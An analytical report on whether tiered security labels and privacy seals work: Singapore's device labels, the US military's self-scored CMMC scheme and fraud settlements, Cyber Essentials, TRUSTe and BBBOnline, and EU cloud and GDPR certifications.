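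Still, TP-Link appears in both lists and went from Level 1 for two basic routers in March 2025 to Level 2 for a gaming router and Level 4 for two home Wi-Fi systems in late 2026. It may seek higher levels for its more expensive products. The agency had cut the Level 2 fee from 418 to 142 dollars in April 2025, but a few hundred dollars is very little compared with the cost of designing a router. TP-Link more likely moved to Level 2 because the government had announced that Level 2 would soon be compulsory.

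Another difficulty is that the levels have changed. Until October 2022, Level 2 was mainly about how a maker developed and maintained its products. The agency then moved those requirements to Level 3 and based Level 2 on the European standard. A Level 2 label from July 2022 therefore reflects different requirements than one from November 2026.

### The government raises the floor for routers

In March 2026, Singapore's government announced that home routers would have to meet Level 2 instead of Level 1, a change it expected to take effect by the end of 2027. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026) explains that attackers use routers to reach other devices in the home or to flood websites with traffic. An international operation had found more than 2,700 infected devices in Singapore, including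 routers. The ministry considers Level 1 insufficient against attacks that exploit weak encryption, authentication or data storage, which Level 2 covers.

Mitchell and colleagues had proposed this in 2022, pointing out that it would be easy to administer because both levels rely on the maker's declaration. This reliance is also a weakness, because routers will need more protections to meet the new minimum, but nobody will have to test whether they have them.

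The decision suggests that the government didn't expect voluntary labels to bring enough routers up to Level 2. But the scheme made the rule easier to write, because makers already knew what Level 2 involved, laboratories were assessing it, and some routers on sale met it. Grades on home energy certificates helped in the same way when England and Wales set a minimum grade for rented homes.

The new rule also makes recent Level 2 labels for routers hard to interpret. Labels normally last three years, so a maker that applied in November 2026 could expect its router to still be on sale when the rule takes effect. ASUS may have chosen Level 2 to attract buyers or to avoid applying twice. Not every maker is adopting Level 2 early, since the Chinese manufacturer ZTE took only Level 1 for a router that month.

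Cameras will be a cleaner test while their labelling remains voluntary. That may not last long, because the government was reviewing whether to require an assessment for them too, according to the ministry's *MDDI’s response to PQ on Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements of Consumer Ip Cameras* (2026).

Australia is due to begin piloting a four-level label much like Singapore's in October 2026, according to Information Age's *Smart devices get cyber safety rating* (2026). Level 1 matches what Australian law has required of smart devices since March 2026. A Level 1 label will therefore show buyers only that a product is legal, so any maker that wants to stand out will need to reach a higher level. The first participants include Telstra and Electrolux, but none of the technology giants.

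### Labels that count abroad

A maker may also seek a higher level because it helps the maker sell in other countries. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* lists the recognition each level receives abroad.

| Country | Lowest Singapore level it accepts | What the maker gets |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Level 1 | Compliance with the product security law |
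| Japan | Level 1 | A simpler application for Japan's STAR-1 label |
| Germany | Level 2 | Recognition as meeting the German label's requirements |
| South Korea | Level 3 | Recognition at the middle of three Korean levels |
| Finland | Level 3, until August 2025 | The Finnish label, which no longer exists |

The most valuable of these is probably compliance with British law, and Level 1 is enough for that. Japan gives no extra credit for a higher level. Germany gives makers a reason to reach Level 2, but they can do so without any testing. Only South Korea now gives them a reason to pay for Level 3, because Korean labels require laboratory tests at every level. Finland used to give them another reason. The ASUS routers show that some makers took advantage of it, but those makers might not have stopped at a lower level without it.

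Recognition of foreign labels can also make the counts misleading. A product with a German label qualifies for Level 2 in Singapore, and one with a Korean label at the middle level qualifies for Level 3. A rise in higher-level labels could therefore come from foreign products whose makers did nothing new. The agency records whether a label was granted through recognition, as in its entry for a camera, *TP-Link InSight S225 4mm* (2026), so a researcher with access to every entry could count those labels separately. It would also help to check whether applications for Level 3 fell after Finland closed its scheme.

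### Do buyers notice the level?

Makers who sell mainly to the public have little reason to climb unless buyers care about the level. Chiang, Emami-Naeini and Cobb, in *IoT labels’ impact on security and privacy concerns*, tested this with 179 Americans in an online survey. Each person read about one labelling scheme and then saw a picture of a smart speaker from an invented brand, with or without a label on the box. There were three schemes:

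- a single label that makers can get by declaring that their product meets the requirements, modelled on Germany's;
- a single label that requires an outside audit, modelled on Finland's;
- a two-level label, modelled on Singapore's, with a declaration for Level 1 and an audit for Level 2.

More than 75% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the speaker's security and privacy when it had no label, compared with fewer than 45% when it had one. But whether the scheme had one level or two, and whether anyone had audited the product, made no measurable difference. People also found the Level 2 label slightly harder to understand than the Level 1 label.

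The study was too small to show that audits don't matter. A label cut the estimated odds of a higher security-concern rating by about three quarters. The estimated effect of an audit was close to zero, but the plausible range runs from cutting those odds by nearly half to raising them by about 70%. Each person saw only one product, whereas a shopper might see a Level 1 camera beside a Level 3 one and wonder about the difference. The researchers also didn't check whether people had understood the description of the scheme.

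Chiang and colleagues recommend that schemes require audits, since buyers seem to trust a label whether or not the device has been audited. But if buyers trust Level 2 as much as Level 3, paying for laboratory tests won't help a maker sell more devices or charge more for them.

A much larger Australian experiment is more encouraging about graded labels. *Helping consumers buy better smart devices* (2025), from the Australian government's behavioural economics team, BETA, describes an online shopping exercise with almost 6,000 people. Participants were 19 percentage points more likely to choose a device when it had a graded shield label than when it had no label. Labels that showed how long the maker guaranteed security updates added 13 or 14 points. This suggests that graded labels give makers a reason to join a scheme. It doesn't show whether makers have a reason to earn a higher grade,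 because the 19-point difference is between labelled and unlabelled devices, not between devices with four shields and devices with one. The purchases were also imaginary, and price may matter more when people spend their own money.

### Are labelled devices more secure?

No published study seems to have tested whether labelled devices suffer fewer attacks than similar unlabelled ones, or whether Level 4 devices suffer fewer than Level 1 devices. Mitchell and colleagues asked the agency in 2022 to review the scheme's effectiveness and publish the findings, including whether fewer insecure devices were on sale. An official told Cybersecurity Magazine that the agency tracks the number of labelled products, movement from lower to higher levels, public awareness and the number of infected devices in Singapore. Only the number of infected devices measures security directly, and it covers labelled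 and unlabelled devices together.

That number, the infected infrastructure the agency detected, rose by 142% in 2025, to 284,300, according to its *CSA’s Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (2026). The rise is weak evidence against the labels, because part of it came from better detection, and many of the infected systems may have been old or never eligible for a label. Infections might also have risen even more without the scheme.

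The labels' requirements should bring some benefit. A ban on universal default passwords removes an easy way for attackers to get in, and a maker normally can't pass Level 3 while its software has known flaws that they could exploit. But new flaws can appear during the three years a label normally lasts. Chiang and colleagues warn that a label could leave people worse off if it makes them less worried about a device that is no safer.

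Cameras would allow a better test than routers, since shops can sell them with or without a label. A researcher could compare infection rates for labelled and unlabelled cameras of similar age and price, ideally from the same makers before and after they joined the scheme. The new router rule will allow another test, because routers that go on sale after 2027 will have to meet Level 2, including those from less careful makers.

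## Can cybersecurity maturity levels be trusted when firms grade themselves?

Makers can get Singapore's two lower device labels without a laboratory test, so it is hard to judge how accurate their declarations are. Accuracy is somewhat easier to judge under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the US military's scheme for its suppliers. Suppliers report a numerical score for their own security, and in a few cases someone else has later scored the same firm against the same requirements.

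The scheme is only partly voluntary. Firms do not have to sell to the US military, but those that want a contract must hold the level it specifies.

### The contract sets the level

The Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which keep sensitive information on their own computers. According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, the department has required suppliers to protect this information since 2016, but its Inspector General found in 2019 that they did so inconsistently. The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to verify compliance, and simplified it in 2024 after complaints about its cost and complexity.

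| Level | Information the firm handles | Security requirements | Who assesses, by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | The firm itself or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Sensitive information tied to critical programmes | The same 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

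Firms at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. Since July 2026, the department has required only the self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2.

CMMC provides little evidence about whether tiers encourage firms to seek higher levels, because the level a firm needs depends on the information it handles. A firm that handles only Level 1 information has no obvious reason to pay for Level 2. The scheme is more useful for judging self-assessment, since some Level 2 firms grade themselves on the same 110 requirements that outside assessors check at other firms.

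### From 110 down to −203

A firm starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on how much damage the gap could do. Of the 110 requirements, 44 are worth 5 points, 14 are worth 3 and 51 are worth 1. The remaining one, a written security plan, has no points because an assessor can't score a firm without it. A firm that met only that requirement would lose 313 points and score −203.

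Suppose a firm meets all but ten requirements. Four of those ten are worth 5 points, three are worth 3 and three are worth 1:

110 − (4 × 5) − (3 × 3) − (3 × 1) = 78.

Level 2 requires the full 110 points. A firm that scores at least 88 can get conditional status if its gaps are minor, but it must then close them within 180 days.

A firm can score below zero while meeting most of the requirements. If it missed only 23 requirements, each worth 5 points, it would score −5 while meeting 79% of the list. A score near −203 is possible only if the firm misses most of the list.

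The Department of Defense's scoring rules, the *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), assign "Low" confidence to any score that a firm generates itself. Government staff carry out the assessments that receive higher confidence ratings.

### Two firms that declared nearly perfect scores

The clearest comparisons of declared and assessed scores come from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from firms that lie to get paid. The Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* describes a Massachusetts firm that worked for the Army and Air Force. The department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* covers LOGZONE, a logistics firm that worked for the Navy. The LOGZONE release gives only the score government assessors found. LOGZONE's declared score comes from the settlement agreement, as reported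 in DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026).

| | MORSECORP | LOGZONE |
|---|---|---|
| Declared score | 104 (January 2021) | 110 (October 2021) |
| Checked score | −142 (July 2022) | −170 (2024) |
| Difference | 246 points | 280 points |
| Who checked | A consultant | Government assessors |
| Settlement | $4.6 million | $507,144 |
| Did the firm admit the facts? | Yes | No |

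These gaps are too large to be disagreements about borderline requirements. To score −170, LOGZONE must have missed at least 76 of the 110 requirements. According to The Record, MORSECORP's consultant found that the company was failing 78% of them.

Each firm's two scores come from different dates, and its security could have worsened in between. LOGZONE's scores are more than two years apart, but the government alleges that its failures began in May 2021, before it declared a perfect score. MORSECORP admitted that it hadn't fully met the requirements at any time from January 2018 to February 2023. It also left the score of 104 in the government's system for 11 months after the consultant's report, and corrected it only after receiving a subpoena.

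The cases can't show how common such false scores are. A whistleblower brought the MORSECORP case. LOGZONE's began with a government assessment, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*, but prosecutors pick the worst gaps and probably wouldn't have pursued a firm that declared 110 and actually scored 104. The two cases do show that a firm could declare a score near the top of the scale, have one near the bottom, and keep its contracts for years.

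### What happened when outsiders checked more firms

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) draws on five audits from 2018 to 2023 that examined 29 contractors. Four audits found contractors that didn't enforce strong passwords or a second login step, and four found contractors that were slow to identify or fix known flaws. All five found that contracting officials had no process for verifying that contractors met the requirements the auditors examined.

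The Inspector General's report confirms that firms were breaking requirements they had agreed to meet. It doesn't compare declared scores with checked ones or give the share of contractors with each weakness, so it can't show how accurate a typical declared score is.

Results from outside assessments come closer to showing whether firms grade themselves accurately. In a survey of 302 defence contractors that MeriTalk describes, 63% of those with an outside assessment passed on their first attempt. The rest presumably thought they were ready, since an assessment is expensive and 97% of the assessed firms had paid for help in preparing. These early applicants were probably among the best prepared, so the failure rate among all contractors could well be higher. But a firm could fail over a few small gaps, which is very different from declaring a score of 110 when the true score is −170.

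The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits CMMC's outside assessors, had to meet the same 110 requirements and found that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It explains that the staff who grade a firm's security are often responsible for it, so any gap they report could look like their own failure. This would inflate scores even at firms whose managers want the truth. The Cyber AB has an interest in showing that self-assessment fails, but its explanation is plausible and doesn't depend on anyone lying.

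The department could measure how accurately firms grade themselves by assessing a random sample of those firms and publishing the average difference between its scores and theirs. It already has the firms' declared scores and its own assessors.

### What a false score costs a careless firm

Typing 110 into a government website is free, so without the threat of prosecution a declared score would be a cheap signal.

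A rough calculation suggests that the threat of a settlement is weak for small contracts. The U.S. Small Business Administration estimates, according to MeriTalk, that compliance costs a small business about $388,600 if it can assess itself. Suppose a firm could save all of that by doing nothing and claiming a perfect score, and that if caught, it would pay as much as LOGZONE did. It would come out ahead on average unless its chance of being caught was above 77%. With a settlement as large as MORSECORP's, an 8% chance would be enough to make compliance cheaper.

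The calculation leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and the harm from an actual break-in, all of which make cheating less attractive. Few firms would save the whole amount, because most have some protections anyway. But the difference between the two results is still informative, because settlements tend to grow with the value of the contracts, while much of the cost of good security doesn't. LOGZONE had received a little over $682,000 under its two contracts. Half of its settlement was restitution, so it paid twice what the government treated as its loss, although the law allows three times.

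Whistleblowers make firms more likely to get caught. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000, and any employee who knows a firm's true score could bring a similar case, so large firms have more to fear than a firm with five employees. Prosecutors also remain active. In November 2026, two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million over similar allegations, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with LOGZONE Over Cybersecurity Deficiencies* (2026).

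### Scores rise while confidence falls

The survey of 302 contractors also asked about their declared scores and how much they trusted those scores. Merrill Research has run the survey every year for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defence contractors.

| Year | Average declared score | Extremely or very confident that the score is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | 33 | 89% |
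| 2026 | 51 | 65% |

The timing of the rise in scores doesn't fit well with the idea that firms are knowingly inflating them. The average rose most between 2024 and 2025, when confidence barely changed. Firms had a stronger reason to declare a high score in 2026 than a year earlier, because CMMC became a condition of some contracts in November 2025.

Firms may instead have learned how much they had misunderstood the requirements. The share who found them very hard to understand fell from 52% to 40% in the year confidence dropped. A manager who now understands a requirement may doubt a score that looked fine a year earlier. In that case, the scores could have become more accurate while people trusted them less.

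The average score of 51 is evidence against widespread lying. It is far below the 88 points needed for even a conditional Level 2, so many firms must be reporting scores they know are too low to qualify. LOGZONE's perfect 110 was unusual.

The results call for some caution because CyberSheath benefits if contractors worry about their scores. Also, only 67% of the firms surveyed had submitted a score, so the 2026 average reflects about 200 firms. The suspension of outside assessments can't explain the fall in confidence, because the interviews took place in May 2026, two months before the suspension, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*.

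### The Pentagon suspends outside assessments

The department had planned to phase CMMC in over three years. Phase I, which began on November 10, 2025, relies on self-assessment. Phase II was to start a year later and require outside assessments for many Level 2 contracts. On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase II and all later phases. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War attributed the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" that it said were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The law blog Byte Back (2026) reports that, under a second memo, officials must remove outside-assessed Level 2 and government-assessed Level 3 from new solicitations. The security requirements still apply, and the department says it will enforce them through self-assessments and some government-led assessments.

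Most of the cost of compliance seems to come from meeting the requirements rather than from the outside assessment, which weakens the cost argument for suspending assessments. The Small Business Administration estimates that compliance costs $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two groups of firms are otherwise similar, the outside assessment and whatever comes with it account for about a third of the higher figure. The department's 2021 estimate for the most expensive type of assessment was $117,768, or about a fifth. Suspending the assessments doesn't reduce the other costs for a firm that keeps meeting the requirements, but it does make the requirements easier to neglect.

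Contractors' responses to the review partly support this. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security company Hive Systems, relays press reports on the department's internal summaries of 997 responses. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some objected to the price of outside assessments.

The department's other reason was "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", as quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*. GAO had warned about this in March, when it found that the department hadn't documented what it would do if there were too few assessors. The Cyber AB counted more than 110 assessor organisations and about 2,000 Level 2 certificates by August 2026, and expected enough capacity by the end of 2028. The department and the Cyber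 AB may both be right, since capacity at the end of 2028 would have come two years too late for firms that needed an assessment in November 2026.

A task force was due to report within 60 days. The department received more than 1,100 responses from industry, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many of the respondents would have had to pay for the assessments, so this support is unsurprising. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reported that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, promised to publish the task force's report. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) described the short- and medium-term steps the task force had outlined. According to Hive Systems, these included a narrower restart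 of Phase II, clearer guidance for assessors, and credit for work done under other security standards. The department had not yet decided on any of them or set a new date for Phase II.

New contracts don't require the certificates that some firms have already paid for. If Phase II returns, other firms may wait longer before paying for one, in case the department suspends it again.

### Who checks the assessors

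Outside assessment also depends on the quality of the assessors. Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) summarises the Inspector General's audit of how 11 assessor organisations received permission to operate. An organisation must first meet 12 conditions, and the auditors found good records for ten of these conditions. But two organisations had received permission without signing the required agreement and code of conduct, and four had received it without anyone confirming that the person in charge of quality control had the right certificate.

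These lapses are less serious than a gap of 280 points, because they concern the assessors' paperwork. An organisation with an unsigned code of conduct may still assess firms competently. The audit raises more concern about supervision, since neither the Cyber AB nor the department had a procedure to confirm that an organisation met all 12 conditions. Government staff could test the assessors better by repeating some of their assessments and comparing the scores.

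Contractors also choose and pay their own assessors, an arrangement that has made auditors more lenient in experiments in other industries. But 37% of firms failed their first attempt, which suggests that assessors weren't passing everyone, at least while few firms needed a certificate.

### Cyber Essentials tests the same requirements twice

Britain's Cyber Essentials, which the government launched in 2014, has two tiers that differ only in how compliance is checked. Both cover firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user accounts and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, a firm answers a questionnaire, a senior manager signs it, and an assessor reads the answers without testing any equipment. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also scans a sample of the firm's computers and tests its defences. Some government contracts require a certificate, but certification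 is voluntary for most firms.

In Singapore's scheme and in CMMC's Level 3, the higher levels add both requirements and stricter checks, so their effects are hard to separate. The Cyber Essentials tiers share the same requirements, so any difference in security between them must come from the checking or the kind of firm that chooses it.

The Plus test also provides a direct measure of how accurate self-assessments are. A firm must complete it within three months of getting its basic certificate, so a failure usually means that its recent answers were wrong. The failure rate would probably understate how common wrong answers are, because a firm that doubts its answers has little reason to pay for a test.

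The British government has promoted Cyber Essentials with insurance data in which organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer claims. Claims are a real outcome, unlike a score, but the comparison doesn't show how many claims the scheme prevented. Suppose firms without the controls make 25 claims per 1,000 policies and firms with them make 2, or 92% fewer. If the second group was already careful enough to make only 5 claims per 1,000 before it joined, the scheme prevented 3 claims per 1,000 rather than the full difference of 23.

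Insurers could test whether the extra checking helps by comparing claims from basic and Plus holders of the same size and trade. If both groups claimed equally often, the extra testing would be hard to justify for ordinary firms, even if some of their questionnaires were very inaccurate.

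## Do data protection seals mark out careful firms?

Most data protection seals have only one tier, so they can't show whether firms work towards a higher one. They are mainly useful for studying when a mark becomes a cheap signal. The evidence on this is better than for device labels, because researchers have compared many websites that display a seal with websites that don't.

### Sites with the TRUSTe seal behaved worse

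TRUSTe began offering privacy seals to websites in 1997 and later charged up to $7,999 a year. It relied mainly on what sites declared about themselves and on complaints from users. Edelman reports that TRUSTe withdrew only two certificates in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a change at any site.

Edelman assessed sealed sites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a different email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. The sample was about 529,000 sites that a large American internet provider identified as among the web's most visited. Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason for some caution.

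| Sites in the sample | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the TRUSTe seal (0.38% against 0.17%), the opposite of what we would see if the seal marked out careful firms. Of the sites with the seal, 94.6% were trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of all sites. If TRUSTe's members had been like other sites, about 23 of them would have been untrustworthy instead of 50. The finding therefore depends on only about 27 extra sites, but that is too many to put down to chance.

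The gap remained after Edelman allowed for each site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. TRUSTe's members may also have tended to run complex sites, and a site with sign-up forms and downloads can fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests than a page of plain text. Among sites with forms or downloads, the link between the seal and bad behaviour was about half as strong but still statistically significant, so complexity seems to explain part of the gap.

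Edelman also expected the seal to attract worse sites over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 2006 figure is below the main sample's 5.4% because it also covers members with too few visitors to be in that sample. This trend is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because Edelman judged every year's members by how their sites behaved at the time of the study. A bad site that had since closed could have been counted as trustworthy, which would make the early years look better than they were.

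### A stricter seal with few members

The Better Business Bureau, an American network that handles complaints about companies, ran BBBOnline. To get its privacy seal, a site had to belong to a local branch, have a satisfactory complaints record, and follow about three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices. BBBOnline also evaluated applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did.

Three of the 287 BBBOnline sites in the sample were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate of other sites. That difference could be chance, so the data can't show that the seal marked out better sites than average. But the difference between BBBOnline's rate of 1.0% and TRUSTe's 5.4% is unlikely to be chance. BBBOnline seems to have avoided TRUSTe's adverse selection, either because its rules kept bad sites out or because its local branches had better businesses as members.

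BBBOnline had issued only 631 privacy certificates. Applicants faced a backlog, and the programme later closed to new applicants. The Better Business Bureau's Reliability seal, which involved less scrutiny, had about 50,000 members. Edelman found sites with the Reliability seal somewhat less trustworthy than those with the privacy seal.

### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website before passing. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy.

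TRUSTe's objection to the measure had some merit, because its rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send or ban downloads that contained spyware. A site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But BBBOnline had no rules on these things either, and its members didn't have the same problem. If SiteAdvisor was too harsh, it was presumably harsh on sites without seals too. Edelman also cites a study of privacy itself, in which LaRose and Rifon scored 200 sites by hand and found that the policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection.

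Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* replies that no informed consumer would want to deal with these sites. One of them, Maxmoolah, held the seal for at least 13 months. In a test, giving it a single email address led to 485 messages a week.

We can't conclude much from the 12% failure rate without knowing how many bad sites applied. TRUSTe also didn't explain what changes it had required, and a site can reword its privacy policy without changing how it handles data. Even if the changes were substantial, Edelman's result could still be right, because the sites TRUSTe attracted might have improved after joining but remained worse than average.

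TRUSTe also said that one of the sites Edelman had named, FunWebProducts, was on its member list only because of a database error. According to Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008), TRUSTe eventually blamed more than a dozen listings on such errors. If 13 of the 50 untrustworthy sites had never held the seal, 37 of the remaining 911 listed sites would be untrustworthy, or 4.1%, still well above the 2.5% for other sites. It would take 28 errors to close the gap. Wrong listings are also a problem because visitors may use the list to check whether a seal is real.

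### The annual reviews TRUSTe skipped

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later investigated whether TRUSTe was doing the checks it promised. TRUSTe's published rules said that it recertified every member annually. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2015), it skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The complaint also says that TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008 but went on recertifying sites whose privacy policies still called it a non-profit. Some of those policies did so until autumn 2013.

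TRUSTe settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2015), it paid $200,000 and may not misrepresent how or how often it checks its members. The order runs until at least 2035.

TRUSTe (2014) said that the skipped reviews were less than 10% of those due and involved clients with agreements lasting several years. According to SecurityWeek, TRUSTe's chief executive said the company had reviewed these clients when their agreements came up for renewal. If the 10% figure is right, more than 10,000 reviews were due, and TRUSTe carried out most of them. The reviews the FTC describes also sound more thorough than Edelman's account of the earlier TRUSTe would suggest, since they included automated scans, interviews and manual testing.

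TRUSTe skipped some of its checks for about seven years while its seal looked the same to visitors. The case doesn't show that the unreviewed sites mishandled anyone's data. TRUSTe's payment came to less than $200 for each skipped review, a small fraction of the highest annual fee. When the FTC announced the settlement, it said each violation of the order could bring a penalty of up to $16,000, which makes it riskier for TRUSTe to skip reviews again.

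### Trade associations compared with certifiers

A certifier earns a fee for each firm it accepts, so it has little short-term reason to be strict. A trade association might be stricter, because its members want to protect their industry's reputation and avoid regulation. Listokin (2015) tested this in *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security* by comparing TRUSTe with the Digital Advertising Alliance, a group of marketing and advertising associations that sets privacy principles for online advertising.

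Listokin examined nearly 10,000 of the most visited websites in 2015 that had also existed in 2007 and 2010. About 4% had TRUSTe certification and 1% belonged to the Alliance. Listokin measured each site's performance by its TrustGauge rating, a ten-point score based on features such as contact details, privacy statements and secure payment pages, and by whether it had reported a data breach since 2005.

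| Comparison | Members of the Alliance | TRUSTe-certified sites |
|---|---|---|
| With all other sites | Better scores, more breaches | Better scores, more breaches |
| With others among the 500 most visited, 2015 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| With similar sites, change from 2007 to 2015 | Mostly no significant difference | Worse scores for newly certified sites, more breaches |

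The first row seems to contradict Edelman because the two studies measured different things. TrustGauge awards points for having a privacy statement, which TRUSTe requires, and for attracting many visitors. Listokin subtracted the points for the TRUSTe seal itself, but not these points. SiteAdvisor tested what sites did with an email address, so it is the better guide to their behaviour.

The last row is the most useful because it compares changes over time at sites in the same industries with similar traffic. Sites that gained TRUSTe certification between 2007 and 2015 became almost 5% less likely to have a good score, relative to the trend among similar sites. Sites certified in both years showed no such decline. Certification may not have caused the decline, since a site that plans to collect more data, for example, may want a seal to reassure its users.

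These results are fragile. Only 58 TRUSTe sites and 25 Alliance members held their status in both years. The two measures barely agreed with each other or with other privacy ratings, which Listokin calls discouraging. Breach records also depend on what firms detect and report. Google helped to fund the research. The study gives no good evidence that either kind of scheme improved privacy, and only weak evidence that certification made it worse. Listokin adds that the Alliance could have raised standards across the industry, in which case comparing members with non-members would miss the benefit.

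### A cloud code with three levels

The EU Cloud Code of Conduct, which was officially approved in May 2021, is one of the few data protection schemes with tiers. Cloud providers join it to show that their services comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to EU Cloud CoC's *Levels of Compliance*, every service must meet all of the code's requirements, and the three levels differ only in the evidence of compliance.

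| Level | Evidence | Entries in the register, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider's own review and documents | 0 |
| 2 | Outside audits or certificates for part of the code, the provider's own evidence for the rest | 33 |
| 3 | Outside audits or certificates for the whole code | 3 |

The counts come from EU Cloud CoC's *List of adherent services* and cover 23 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. An entry can cover one service or many (SAP has ten entries and Microsoft has one), so the number of services is unclear. Cisco has two of the three Level 3 entries, and the Austrian firm Fabasoft has the other.

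In Singapore's device labelling scheme, by contrast, most labels in 2022 were at the lowest level. The difference is likely due to cost. Large cloud providers probably already have security audits because their business customers ask for them, so they can reach Level 2 by submitting reports they have already paid for. A small maker of smart plugs has no such reports.

Level 2 also covers a wide range of auditing. The audits must cover an "adequate share" of the requirements, and the code's monitoring body decides what is adequate. Two services could both be at Level 2 even if audits cover a third of the requirements at one and nearly all of them at the other. A provider at Level 2 therefore can't move up by adding audits unless they cover all the requirements. Each of the register's 36 entries has an identifier that includes a level, and every one matches the service's current level. Unless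 identifiers are updated when a service changes level, none of the services now in the register has moved up since joining.

Even a move to Level 3 would only give customers more reason to believe that the service meets the requirements. It wouldn't mean better data protection, since the requirements stay the same. Nobody has compared breaches or complaints across the levels, so it isn't known whether the audits catch services that would otherwise have passed.

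The register does make one of TRUSTe's failings easier to spot, because it lists when each service was last assessed and when its next assessment is due. In late November 2026, two entries were past their due date, one of which was listed as renewing.

### How many firms hold Article 42 certificates?

Article 42 of the GDPR sets up a stricter kind of seal. EDPB's *GDPR certification* (2026), a factsheet from the board of European data protection regulators, outlines the process. An organisation applies voluntarily to an accredited certification body, which assesses and then monitors it. A national regulator must first approve the criteria, or the EDPB must do so if the seal is to be valid throughout Europe. According to *Article 42 Certification*, a certificate lasts at most three years, and the regulator can withdraw it if the certifier doesn't. TRUSTe had no comparable supervision when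 Edelman studied it.

Some schemes add further conditions. Luxembourg's GDPR-CARPA requires an assurance report under an international auditing standard, according to Grant Thornton's *About GDPR-CARPA*. The country's regulator approved the scheme, the first under Article 42, in May 2022, four years after the GDPR took effect.

Nobody seems to have published a total of certificates for 2026. EDPB's *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, the official register, had 17 entries that August, but these are approved schemes and rules for accrediting certifiers, not certified firms. The French regulator's map, *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (CNIL, 2026), showed a dozen schemes in January, two of which certify data protection officers or training providers rather than how an organisation handles data. Europrivacy's *Registry of Certificates* lists certificates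 under one of the European seals, but it gives no overall count, and users can search it only by entering at least three characters.

The limited evidence suggests that certificates are uncommon. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) relays businesses' view that certification "is not widely used". Britain kept a version of Article 42 after leaving the EU, and O'Brien's *UK GDPR certification under Art. 42* describes progress there as slow.

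### Do stricter seals have fewer takers?

| Seal | How a firm gets it | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| BBBOnline Reliability | Less scrutiny than for the privacy seal | About 50,000 members |
| TRUSTe | Mainly the site's own statements | 1,554 sites in January 2006 |
| BBBOnline privacy | Local membership and a detailed evaluation | 631 certificates in all |
| EU Cloud Code of Conduct | The monitoring body reviews evidence, usually including outside audits | 36 entries in November 2026 |
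| Article 42 | Assessment by an accredited body against approved criteria | No published total |

Fewer firms seem to take up stricter seals, but most of these comparisons are rough because the seals date from different decades and only cloud providers can join the cloud code. The clearest comparison is between the two BBBOnline seals, which one organisation offered in the same period, but the backlog may have put applicants off as much as the rules did.

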